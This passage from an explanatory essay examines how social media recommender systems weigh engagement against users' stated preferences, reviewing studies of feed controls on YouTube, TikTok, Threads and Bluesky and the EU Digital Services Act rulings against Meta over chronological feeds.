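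The second number is nearly fifty times the first, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.72 percent as the share of people who preferred hidden counts. It would be just as wrong to say that 35 percent preferred them. If the two groups of users were otherwise alike, the results divide people roughly as follows:

| Group | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Hide the counts even if they have to change a setting | 0.72% |
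| Show the counts even if they have to change a setting | 65% |
| Keep whichever setting they are given | about 34% |

The last group may not care, may not have noticed, or may have a preference too weak to make them look for the setting. The test doesn't show which of these is true, and in every case whoever picks the default decides for them.

The 65 percent show that most users will change a setting when something they are used to disappears. But a change in ranking is harder to see than a missing like count. If a platform doubled the weight on stated preferences overnight, most users would have no particular moment to notice and object, so more of them would probably stay with a ranking default than stayed with the like-count default.

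Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10 percent of users opted out of its ranked feed. The rest may have liked the ranked feed, or may have left it on for the same reasons that a third of Meta's users didn't change their like-count settings.

### One YouTube button, two very different results

For people who do find the controls, the evidence on whether they work is better than one might expect, but the results conflict. In the largest study, in 2022, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* explains that the extension sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group. In a control group, the button did nothing.

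Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those that people had rejected. Its *Does this button work?* concluded that the controls "really don't" work. Researchers compared about 40,000 pairs of videos themselves and used a machine-learning model to help analyse the full set of 567,880,195. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent.

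YouTube replied that Mozilla had misunderstood the tools, which act on a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. This is a fair point about how to read the numbers, since someone who rejects one video about a plane crash may still want others. It is less convincing as a defence of the design, because someone who presses "Not interested" on that video quite likely wants to avoid the topic, and the button doesn't let them specify whether they are rejecting the topic or only the video.

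Liu and colleagues tested the same "Not interested" button in August 2022 and found it much more effective. They used automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic and then tried to remove the topic from its recommendations by repeating a single method. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. It had little effect on the videos suggested beside the one playing, but watching the 40 videos hadn't changed those suggestions much either.

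The same button prevented 11 percent of unwanted recommendations in Mozilla's study and removed 88 percent in Liu and colleagues'. Some of the gap exists because the studies used different measures. The rest probably comes from how the button was used and what was watched between presses. Liu and colleagues used their accounts to reject one topic repeatedly and watched nothing new. Mozilla's volunteers rejected all sorts of videos, and may have gone on watching similar ones between presses. The button's effect for ordinary people is closer to the 11 percent than to the 88 percent, which is nearer to what it can do for someone single-minded.

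The survey by Liu and colleagues fits this reading. People who had used the controls rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective than "Not interested". This ranking matches Mozilla's results but is the reverse of the ranking from the tests with automated accounts.

### TikTok in 2026

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on TikTok's phone app in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. An automated account searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its main feed, watching any on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers then copied the account's main-feed viewing history to several new accounts by replaying the data the app had sent to TikTok. Because these accounts shared the same history, any later difference in their feeds should come from what each account did next.

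In a first test, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16 percent for accounts that began to skip them, and 4.75 percent for accounts that watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". The last figure wasn't significantly different from the share in a feed with no personalisation. Reaching it took about ten presses per account, which is little effort for someone who knows where the button is.

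This result is stronger than it may seem because those accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it. TikTok therefore received a signal of interest and a conflicting instruction about the same video, and the instruction had more effect. Across fifteen longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

The instruction was less reliable once the presses stopped. In the last phase, half of the accounts that had been rejecting a topic began to watch it again, while their twins went on rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the first account got significantly more of the topic than its twin:

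| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect lasted in ten of fifteen runs, compared with four for skipping. With only five runs per topic, the differences between topics could easily be due to chance. Sports betting is also much rarer on TikTok than cooking, so TikTok may have had fewer betting videos to bring back.

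Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see the same effects. Their accounts had one interest, never liked or shared anything, and complained more persistently than most people would. They point out that a button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint people who expected more. More generally, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings about TikTok's recommender are hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly. It also reports a lack of audits of Instagram and YouTube Shorts, so there is much less outside evidence about Meta's controls than about TikTok's.

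### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

A relapse isn't necessarily a failure. An account that starts watching cooking videos again might belong to somebody who has taken up cooking again and would be annoyed if TikTok still acted on a month-old complaint. It might also belong to somebody who is trying to give the videos up. The automated accounts had no wishes, so the audit can't show which kind of user TikTok was treating correctly. The European Commission has taken the less charitable view that the effect of TikTok's button wears off.

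Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives an example of how the problem arises. A friend is being tested for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything about it. The results are reassuring and you both move on, but your feed keeps showing you articles about the illness. You tell the platform to stop. A few days later you open one related article, perhaps because the headline frightened you, and it is unclear whether your instruction still applies.

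If the platform treats a user's instruction as one more signal, nobody can say in advance whether it will have a lasting effect. Suppose a user asks to see fewer posts about an illness. To use invented numbers, the request lowers those posts' scores by 0.5, and each article the user opens about the illness raises them by 0.1. The fifth article cancels the request without the user knowing. A larger reduction would only delay this.

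Trattner's answer is that people make different requests, and a platform should find out which one they mean. Reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice each call for a different response to later behaviour:

| Request | What the feed does | If the user later opens a related post | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | shows less of the topic | may gradually show more again | no fixed date |
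| Pause | recommends none of it | keeps to the pause | on the agreed date |
| Exclusion | recommends none of it | keeps to the exclusion | when the user lifts it |

Trattner would let reductions adapt, as long as their meaning is clear, but thinks only a deliberate choice by the user should end a pause or an exclusion early. Users could still search for a paused or excluded topic and see it from accounts they follow.

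Another reason to treat a reduction differently from an exclusion is that a reduced topic still appears in the feed, where the user can keep clicking on it without thinking. The woman who asked for fewer political fights reads every one that remains, and a recommender that learns from this will bring back the rest. An excluded topic no longer appears in the feed, so a user who comes across it has usually searched for it or followed a link from a friend. That is better evidence that the user has changed their mind, and the platform could respond by asking whether to lift the exclusion instead of lifting it silently.

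Strict exclusions have drawbacks too. Software has to decide which posts belong to a topic, and it will make mistakes, so a person who excludes an illness could miss a report about a new vaccine at their local clinic. People also forget what they have excluded. Both problems are easier to manage if the platform shows users a list of their instructions and how it has interpreted them, as Trattner suggests, than if it lets the instructions gradually lose their effect.

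Current controls don't cover these requests evenly. Hidden Words can exclude words but not subjects. Facebook's snooze pauses suggested posts for 30 days, but it applies to all of them at once. It's uncertain how long the reduction from "Not interested" lasts, and the boost from Facebook's "Show more" was temporary at launch, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*. Threads has the clearest time limits, since users of Your Algo choose how long a request lasts, up to seven days. Somebody who wants less stressful news for a year would have to repeat the request every week.

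## Should users be able to set the trade-off themselves?

On Threads and Facebook, people can now type what they want to see, but Meta decides how much the request counts. A platform could let users decide that too by adding a control, such as a slider from "what I usually click on" to "what I asked for". Engineers already know how to build one, but hardly any researchers have let people try it, so we know less about whether they would use it well.

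### How a written request enters the ranking score

The most fully worked-out design is CTRL-Rec, in which Carroll and colleagues add the term $w\,v(u,i,r)$ to the usual ranking score. The difficult part is computing $v$, the predicted fit between an item and a request. A language model can judge fit, but a platform with ten million videos would need ten million judgments for each new request.

Carroll and colleagues therefore had language models do the slow work in advance. One model generated requests that film viewers might make, including passing moods, standing rules and strict conditions such as horror from the 1990s without zombies. Another rated how well films matched the requests, from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, a film with a 20 percent probability of a 3, a 50 percent probability of a 4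 and a 30 percent probability of a 5 would score 4.1.

They then used 220,000 of these examples to train two smaller models. One turns a request into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other turns a film into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both models until multiplying the two lists number by number, and adding up the results, roughly reproduces the language model's judgment:

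$$v(u,i,r)\approx f(u,r)^{\top}g(i)$$

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, one for humour and one for cruelty. The request "funny but not mean" might become (0.9, −0.6). A gentle comedy at (0.8, 0.1) would score $0.72-0.06=0.66$, and a cruel one at (0.9, 0.9) would score $0.81-0.54=0.27$. Real embeddings are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

The platform can work out the lists for all its items ahead of time, so a new request takes one run of a small model and some arithmetic. For ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this takes at least a hundred million times less computing than asking the language model about everything.

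The saving also lets a request influence which items the recommender retrieves as candidates. X, for example, scores only a few thousand candidate posts each time someone opens the feed, so if no post about tides is among them, no trade-off weight can put one at the top.

### What CTRL-Rec achieved with films

In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues picked pairs of people from a large set of film ratings and tried to make the first person's top ten recommendations resemble the second person's. They first applied the best combination of genre and decade filters they could find. Then a language model, playing the user, reviewed the results and wrote requests to bring the lists closer, with up to three attempts. Filters alone closed most of the gap when the two people's tastes were far apart. Written requests closed about 30 to 45 percent of the remaining gap.

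The simulated user knew which ten films it was aiming for and was scored on its best attempt. Real people rarely have such a list in mind, so the simulation shows how far requests can move a feed, but not whether people can move it where they want.

For that, the researchers recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with filters alone and eight minutes with filters and written requests. The first four measures below are ratings on a seven-point scale:

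| Measure | With written requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Able to express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort needed | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Recommended films already watched | 5% | 15% |

The differences in effort and in "Interested" marks were not statistically significant, but the others were. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved control and satisfaction without reducing engagement. The improvement in control and satisfaction is well supported for film enthusiasts in a short session, although participants could see which version had the new feature and may have rated it generously. The evidence on engagement is weaker, because a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate fall, and pressing "Interested" on a film is very different from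 spending an evening on a video app.

### The weight that no user set

Carroll and colleagues think platforms could easily let users choose the trade-off. In the Letterboxd study, however, the researchers fixed the weight at 0.995 for everyone, so participants could choose what to ask for but not how much their requests counted. The higher ratings are therefore evidence for written requests, but they provide almost no evidence about a user-set trade-off.

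The 0.995 weight also can't be compared with the 0.375 at which the post about tides overtook the quarrel, because that example added raw scores, while CTRL-Rec mixes ranks. If the two weights in the mix add up to one, one place in the fit ranking counts as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. Engagement can still change the order, because the dataset has about 87,000 films. A film in 110th place for fit would rank above one in 10th place if it were more than 19,900 places higher for engagement. If the researchers instead used ranks in their additive formula, a weight of 0.995 would make fit and engagement count almost equally.

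Users should not have to work out what a slider's setting means for their feed. A label such as "about seven of your next ten posts will match your request" would be much more informative than a number between 0 and 1, and users could check it by scrolling.

One participant's experience suggests why a slider might be worth having. She began with a detailed request, then realised that she didn't "want to just be given exactly what I want", and deliberately made her wording vaguer. She seems to have wanted the original request to carry less weight, but had no way to set that directly.

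People who build recommenders don't know the right weight for stated preferences either. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke et al., 2025) describes a daily newsletter whose subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics. The software ranks articles once by those ratings and once by past clicks, then merges the results. The builders found that choosing the blend was "not straightforward", partly because few standard metrics measure whether a recommender respects what people have said. They mostly judge the blend by reading the recommendations themselves, which they find unsatisfactory. Subscribers could judge their own newsletters the same way, and would know better what they meant by their ratings.

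### What people did with sliders and modes

A few researchers have given people working controls over a recommender. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) report on 102 Americans who used a political news recommender in 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also had sliders to set how much they wanted of each of 11 topics and which political leaning they preferred. The recommender sent this group to the sliders after every five articles, so even people who would never have looked for a settings page saw the controls.

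The sliders' effects varied with how extreme users' feeds were at the start. The researchers rated how extreme the recommended articles were on a scale from 0 to 2. Among slider users, the average fell by 0.40 in the third who started with the most extreme feeds and by 0.43 in the middle third, but rose by 0.15 in the most moderate third. All three changes differed from those in the group without sliders at the usual 5 percent significance level, but not at the stricter threshold the researchers used to account for running several tests. Recommendations also became less politically varied, both with and without sliders. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that user control will automatically produce balanced news diets, but they are roughly what one would expect if people want different things.

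Those readers moved sliders within the stated-preference part of the score. The researchers fixed the mix at 40 percent for predicted up-votes and 60 percent for the match with the sliders.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried giving X users 19 sliders, one for each value in a widely used psychological theory, such as caring, tradition, wealth and novelty. Users could set each slider from −1 to 1. A language model scored how strongly every post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The system multiplied each score by the user's setting for that value and added the results to get the post's ranking score. If someone set caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the other sliders to 0, a post that scored 4 for caring and 2 for wealth would get a ranking score of 3.

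The 250 participants arranged their own feeds this way, and the maximum number of sliders they could move varied from one to all 19. They then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds and had to say which one followed their settings and which was X's usual ranking. People who had moved one slider were right 72.6 percent of the time, and people who had moved more were right 61.5 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. If everybody who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, people recognised the settings they had chosen minutes earlier in only about 45 percent of cases with one slider and 23 percent with more.

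In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study, the 47 people who could move every slider got feeds whose order had almost no correlation with X's order. But the researchers left engagement out of their formula, apart from using X's order to break ties. They also took the posts from X's "For You" feed, which had already selected them largely for engagement. Participants could trade caring against wealth, but couldn't trade either against engagement. The researchers didn't ask which feed people would rather keep, so the low correlation doesn't establish that people disliked X's ranking.

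*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) comes closest to testing a choice of trade-off over several weeks. In the study, 22 people in six countries used a film recommender for 53 days and could switch at any time between standard personalisation and a diverse mode, in which 60 percent of the selection added genre variety. Participants clicked on 65.4 percent of recommendations in the standard mode and 62.1 percent in the diverse mode. They changed settings 248 times, or about once every five days each, though this count includes display and explanation settings.

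Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation, but the gap in click rates is small and they report no significance test. If each mode supplied half of the 1,867 recommendations, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Clicks are also an odd way to judge the modes, because a person might switch to the diverse mode to get away from the films they always click on, and a lower click rate wouldn't mean they regretted it. How long people chose to stay in each mode would be better evidence.

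### Autonomy and the midnight problem

The simplest argument for letting users set the trade-off is that the feed takes up their own time. Adults normally decide for themselves whether to spend an evening learning about tides or watching strangers quarrel, and a platform has no special expertise in that choice. People also keep the right to decide even when they decide badly. The argument applies much more strongly to effects on the user than to effects on other people, so it does not entitle users to switch off the ranking terms that limit spam or abuse.

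If users can set the trade-off, it is unclear which version of the user decides. In the two-selves model, a person who carefully sets the slider in the morning may move it back at midnight. If there is a 1 percent chance of this each time she opens the app, and she opens it ten times a day, the chance that her setting lasts a week is about 50 percent. At 5 percent per visit, it is under 3 percent.

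In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tested whether an easy switch would undo people's intentions in this way. They built a phone app with two modes for watching YouTube videos. Explore opened on a page of recommendations and played the next video automatically. Focus opened on a search box, hid recommendations unless the user asked for them, and stopped after each video. Forty-six people who wanted to change their YouTube habits used each mode for a week, then had a third week in which they could switch freely.

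In the last week, participants switched between Focus and Explore a median of 8.5 times. Most of their reasons don't sound like weak self-control. One participant used Focus for tasks such as fixing a flat tyre and thought of Explore as entertainment. Others searched for a particular video in Focus, watched it, and then turned on Explore to see related ones. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for sense of control was 5.4 with the switch, 5 in Focus and 4.1 in Explore.

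The difference between the switch and Focus wasn't quite statistically significant, and the free week always came last, when people knew the app best. Explore was also worse than an ordinary feed, because the researchers had added "viral" to every search to bring up distracting results. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that people given a switch will immediately abandon their better intentions, though they may do so later. Lukoff and colleagues describe earlier work on HabitLab, a tool whose users tended to set strict limits on their own browsing at first and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to go back.

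A user who moves the slider back may be correcting a setting she made too high when she felt unusually disciplined, rather than giving in to impulse. The difficulty of protecting her from passing impulses without trapping her in a setting she no longer wants is mainly one of timing.

### Different people, different weights

If half of a platform's users would choose a trade-off weight of 0.2 and the other half 0.6, any single weight will rank some items wrongly for at least half of them. An A/B test can't fix this, because it can only find the weight that does best on average. The news readers who moved their feeds in opposite directions suggest that such differences are real. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) also cites an earlier experiment by Harper and others in which people with the same recommender and controls adjusted it in very different ways.

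A platform could try to learn a personal weight for each user, as Pinterest does for saves and related images. But if it learns the weight from engagement, it will tend to conclude that everybody wants more engagement. It needs information other than clicks to find out how much each person wants their clicks to count.

One objection is that most people won't bother, and the low use of existing controls supports it. Studies of newer controls have mixed findings on how much effort they take. Letterboxd users didn't find written requests significantly more work than filters. People with 19 value sliders didn't report a significantly heavier load than people with one, though some complained of too many options. Some of those with a limit complained that they couldn't move enough of them. In *Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2025), 15 people on the social network Bluesky built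 feeds from written descriptions and used them for a median of 11 days. According to Goyal and colleagues, those participants valued seeing how the feed worked, but found building one more effort than they were used to.

Goyal and colleagues compared three sets of controls in their own Bluesky tool, PILOT, with ten participants. Several found the simplest set more demanding than the richer ones. Seven found that the tool had misinterpreted why they pressed a button under a post, and correcting it took extra work. The researchers also describe "preference debt", in which quick reactions pile up as stored rules and someone eventually has to clear out those that no longer fit.

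All these people had agreed to take part in a study, and researchers paid many of them for their attention, so the results probably understate the effort problem. But a control that 3 percent of people use can still be worthwhile for them, and it doesn't burden the rest if they can ignore it. The objection is stronger against relying on user control alone, because the platform still sets the trade-off for everyone who leaves the slider where it is.

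### Correcting mistakes without knowing the right setting

Users can notice errors that a platform can't see in its own data. The platform may have misread a request, or may be giving weight to predictions of fit that work badly for someone with unusual tastes. The best weight on a signal depends on the signal's accuracy, which was the strongest technical argument for letting platforms choose, but a user can adjust the weight without knowing the accuracy. If turning up the weight on her request fills the feed with irrelevant posts, she can turn it down again.

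Letting users set the trade-off only works if they can tell that their feed has changed and which control changed it. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, write that controls are "useless if you do not know which knob to turn". They interviewed 12 people who used Chinese recommendation apps every day. All of them had noticed their feeds becoming repetitive. Nine said they wanted something different but couldn't say what, and one would open the search bar and stare at it.

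Xie and Qi's system, RED-REC, prompts users to adjust their feeds instead of waiting for them to ask. It shows them what their feed consists of, for instance 75 percent food and fashion, and offers a few options to click, such as less food or a surprise. After at most one more question, it replaces 20 to 30 percent of the feed with new material at each refresh. In a laboratory study with 28 people, those using RED-REC explored an average of 7.4 categories and typed a median of zero characters, compared with 4.1 categories and 73 characters for those who had to start a conversation with a chatbot themselves.

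A summary like this would also help users set a trade-off slider. A user who reads "Two of your last 50 posts matched your request" has a reason to turn the weight up. A single slider is easier to adjust than nineteen, because users can only move it up or down.

The drawback is that whoever writes the options makes part of the choice for users. If the software offers "more travel", "less food" or "a surprise", few people will think of asking for a shorter feed. Xie and Qi have email addresses at Xiaohongshu, one of the apps their interviewees used, and a company that runs a feed has no strong reason to offer "show me less of everything".

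### What a slider could reveal, and how a platform could rig it

The settings people choose on a slider would be useful evidence because they would show how people want their clicks weighed against their survey answers, which neither the clicks nor the answers show. If most people who tried the slider settled well above the default, the platform would have a good reason to raise the default for everyone.

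The people who try a slider for this trade-off won't be typical, and many will leave it near where it started. A platform could test for the second problem by starting each user's slider at a random position. If people who start at 0.2 and people who start at 0.8 both end up around 0.5, they probably have a real preference. If they mostly stay near where they started, their settings are very weak evidence of what they want, and the platform shouldn't claim that users chose them.

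A company that wants to keep engagement high might well be tempted to undermine a slider that lets users set the trade-off. It can cap or reset the slider, hide it three menus deep, or label one end "Best for you" and the other "Limited". Names can affect how people use a control even when nobody means to mislead them. Lukoff and colleagues knew that calling their modes Explore and Focus could influence how people used them, but kept the names because they were easy to remember.

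The blind comparison that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used would be a good way to test whether a slider has a noticeable effect. An auditor could show people two unlabelled feeds, one that follows their setting and one that ignores it, and ask which is which. If people can't tell the feeds apart even with the slider at its maximum, it gives them no meaningful control. If 70 percent of answers are correct, about 50 answers are enough for an 80 percent chance of ruling out guesswork. If only 60 percent are correct, it takes about 200. Both numbers are far smaller than the millions of users a platform may need to detect a small change in satisfaction.

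### What it would cost the platform

Platforms worry that people who turn down engagement will spend less time on the app and see fewer ads. They are probably right about some users. When Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, 37 percent of the changes people wanted to make were about spending less time there, and only 5 percent were about spending more. A control that helped users who want to spend less time on YouTube would reduce their watch time.

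About half of the changes concerned the kind of video instead, with 28 percent asking for more of something and 23 percent for less. These changes are much less certain to conflict with revenue. In an experiment with 9,386 people and five alternative rankings, Stray and colleagues reduced polarization without lowering engagement. Researchers designed those rankings, so the experiment can't show what users would do with a slider, but it weakens the idea that any departure from the platform's own ranking must cost the platform money.

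The total cost to the platform also depends on how many people use the slider. If 3 percent of users move it and then spend 10 percent less time on the app, total time falls by 0.3 percent, assuming they previously spent an average amount of time there. A platform can afford that, and might recover some of it from people who would otherwise have quit. If a third of users did the same, the loss would be over 3 percent, and the company would have a strong reason to make the slider harder to find. The revenue objection is therefore a weak argument against offering a slider, but it is a reason to expect platforms to be more willing to offer one than to promote it.

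### Sliders, modes, requests and locks

The designs that researchers have tried give people different parts of the decision:

| Design | What the user chooses | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | how much stated preferences count | people who want a bit more or less | small changes are hard to notice |
| Named modes | one of a few ready-made settings | needs that change during the day | the platform decides what each name means |
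| Written request | what the feed should contain | specific or unusual wishes | the platform usually keeps control of the weight |
| Lock | how long a setting lasts | people who expect to give in | a bad choice lasts too |

A slider is the most direct way to set the trade-off, but the recognition results suggest that people won't notice fine adjustments. Three or four steps would probably serve them as well as a hundred, especially with a preview of the next ten posts at each step. A slider with so few steps is almost the same as a set of modes. The advantage of modes is that people can switch between them without thinking about weights, as the SwitchTube users did when they went from repairing a tyre to relaxing.

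Written requests supply the preferences that a slider weighs, so the two belong together. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a feed that follows written instructions, each with "up" and "down" controls for its strength. Nobody has tested the proposal, but it would have suited the Letterboxd participant who liked her request but wanted it to have less effect. It would also let users make one request strong and another mild.

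People seem to distinguish readily between things they are sure about and matters of degree. In Goyal and colleagues' first study, seven people could filter posts out of a Bluesky feed or give words and authors a positive or negative weight. They used filters for things they were sure about and weights for matters of degree, though one participant avoided filters so as not to miss anything. The tool combined these weights with how recent a post was and showed the calculation under each post. A large platform could do the same and include engagement in the calculation, but an explanation that listed sixty predictions would need to be shortened.

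A lock can keep people from undoing at midnight the limits they set earlier, and the main question is how strict to make it. Apple's Screen Time lets people tap past their own limits, so it is easy to live with but also easy to bypass. Freedom, a website blocker, can be set so that people cannot override it. Lukoff and colleagues note that stricter tools generally cut screen time more but can frustrate people so much that they stop using them.

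A delay seems better than either for a feed. The user could strengthen her request at any time. If she had chosen the lock, a change back towards engagement would take effect only the next morning, and she could cancel it before then. A midnight impulse would usually pass by morning, and a considered change would be delayed by only one night. The lock should be optional, because many people don't have this problem and would find the delay irritating.

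A lock on the user's setting should also bind the platform. If it preserved only the number, the platform could weaken the user's request without their knowledge by rescaling its engagement scores. The platform would instead have to keep the effect steady, for example by adjusting the hidden weight so that about seven posts in ten still match the request.

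## What do laws that require a choice of feed achieve?

Governments that want users to have a say over their feeds have mostly required platforms to explain how they rank posts, or to offer a second feed that people can switch to, instead of regulating the trade-off weight. The European Union and China already have such rules, and Australia's government proposed one in September 2026. These laws are easier to write than a rule about weights, which would also have to specify the scoring method. But someone who wants a different balance between clicks and stated preferences may not want either feed.

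### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, and two of its articles deal directly with recommender systems. Article 27, in the text from the Council of the European Union, requires a platform to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in plain language in its terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing them. The platform must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. The law firm Freshfields lists watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters.

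If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, Article 27 also gives users the right to pick one and change their choice at any time. The control has to be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the ranking happens. A menu at the top of the feed would qualify, but a page deep in the account settings probably wouldn't.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give each of their recommender systems at least one option that isn't based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

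Neither article requires a platform to publish its weights. A platform could say, without giving any numbers, that watch time matters most because it helps predict what people will enjoy. The articles also don't require a platform to ask people what they want, or to give their answers any weight. A smaller platform with only one way of ranking doesn't have to create another.

Platforms can also keep the profiled feed as the default. Christel Schaldemose, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, wanted recommender systems to be off unless people opted in. That proposal failed, according to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*.

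### A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement

It is easy to assume that the Article 38 option is a feed without engagement ranking, but the law only rules out profiling. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it replaced personal recommendations with videos that were popular where the user lived and around the world, as Social Media Today reported. In terms of the ranking score, such a feed could use

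$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_k w_k\,\bar f_k(i)$$

where $\bar f_k(i)$ is how often people in general take action $k$ on item $i$. The user $u$ has disappeared from the formula, but the weights on likes, replies and watch time can stay exactly as they were.

The option without profiling may also leave out the user's stated preferences. A written request is personal data, and software that uses it to predict which posts someone will like is arguably profiling them. Following an account is the only kind of stated preference that clearly still affects the chronological feeds several platforms offer.

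The user in the earlier example asked for posts that teach her something, and the two candidates were a quarrel and an explanation of tides. A popularity feed would not use her request, and would rank the quarrel first if most people engage more with quarrels. A chronological feed would rank the newer post first, provided she followed both authors. She wanted to raise $w$, but she couldn't do so in either feed because neither ranking uses it.

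### An option that few people could find

YouTube's version is hard to use even for people who want it. According to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the European digital rights network EDRi submitted to the Belgian regulator in March, users can get recommendations without profiling only by switching off YouTube History, the list of videos they have watched. This takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and none of the screens mentions that a recommender without profiling exists.

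Once the history is off, the home page is blank except for a prompt to turn it back on, which takes two clicks. Recommendations still appear beside a video that is playing. EDRi is a party to the dispute, but anyone can easily check the number of steps.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, which might be expected to catch such problems. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines the audit reports, the audits overlook whether users understand the controls and notice any change in their recommendations. YouTube's auditors, from the accounting firm EY, compared the recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an effect. That doesn't contradict EDRi, because a setting can work for the few people who find it. The audit reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although people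 use the two platforms differently.

EDRi suggests putting a menu on the home page and separating it from the watch history. It also suggests filling the blank page with the videos other users have watched most in the past hour, day or week. Such a page would be a real improvement for people who object to profiling, but it would still rank videos by engagement.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had chronological feeds, but users couldn't make them the default. The apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone closed and reopened the app or moved between sections.

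In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about this to the Irish regulator. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that Bits of Freedom then asked Meta to respect users' choices and went to the Amsterdam District Court after Meta refused. It used a fast procedure for urgent cases because a Dutch parliamentary election was due on 29 October.

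The court ruled on 2 October that Meta had broken Article 27. It reasoned that picking the other feed is a deliberate act, and that someone who moves to another part of the app hasn't decided to undo it. The judge also found that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue", which breached Article 25, the DSA's ban on designs that manipulate users or impair their free decisions. Bits of Freedom (2025) quotes the judge as calling the design "a significant disruption of the autonomy of Facebook and Instagram users".

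The court gave Meta two weeks to preserve users' choice of feed when they changed sections or restarted the app, and to make the non-profiled option easy to reach on several screens where it wasn't. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to €5 million in total.

Meta argued that the orders should lapse after the election, since the matter would no longer be urgent. It also argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri (2026) points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply.

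The day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the orders until 31 December (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*, 2025). The judges accepted that Meta had to change core systems, test them and get updates approved by Apple and Google, and they thought a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. They also stressed that the orders would still apply after the election. The decision is defensible, but it meant that the old design was still in place when Dutch users voted.

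Meta made the changes for about 96 percent of users on 6 January 2026, and the rest had to wait until at least mid-March. Shortly before the appeal hearing, it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, but said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld both orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

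Bits of Freedom didn't win on every point. The judges rejected its argument that the small arrow that opens Instagram's feed menu was too obscure. It had also complained that people who chose the chronological feed lost direct access to features such as private messages, but the judges didn't rule on this because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a claim to it. This leaves open whether a platform may make the alternative feed less useful in other ways.

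In May 2026, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only the Netherlands, and EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) objects that users elsewhere in Europe must wait longer for the same freedom. According to Fabbri, as of July the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of what Article 27 requires of these controls.

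The court's reasoning could matter well beyond chronological feeds, because Article 27 covers any options a platform offers for ordering posts. A platform that gave European users a slider for the trade-off would probably have to keep their settings too. Hardly any of the designs researchers have tested would be much use without such a rule. But the duty begins only once a platform offers the option, so a company can avoid it by not offering a slider.

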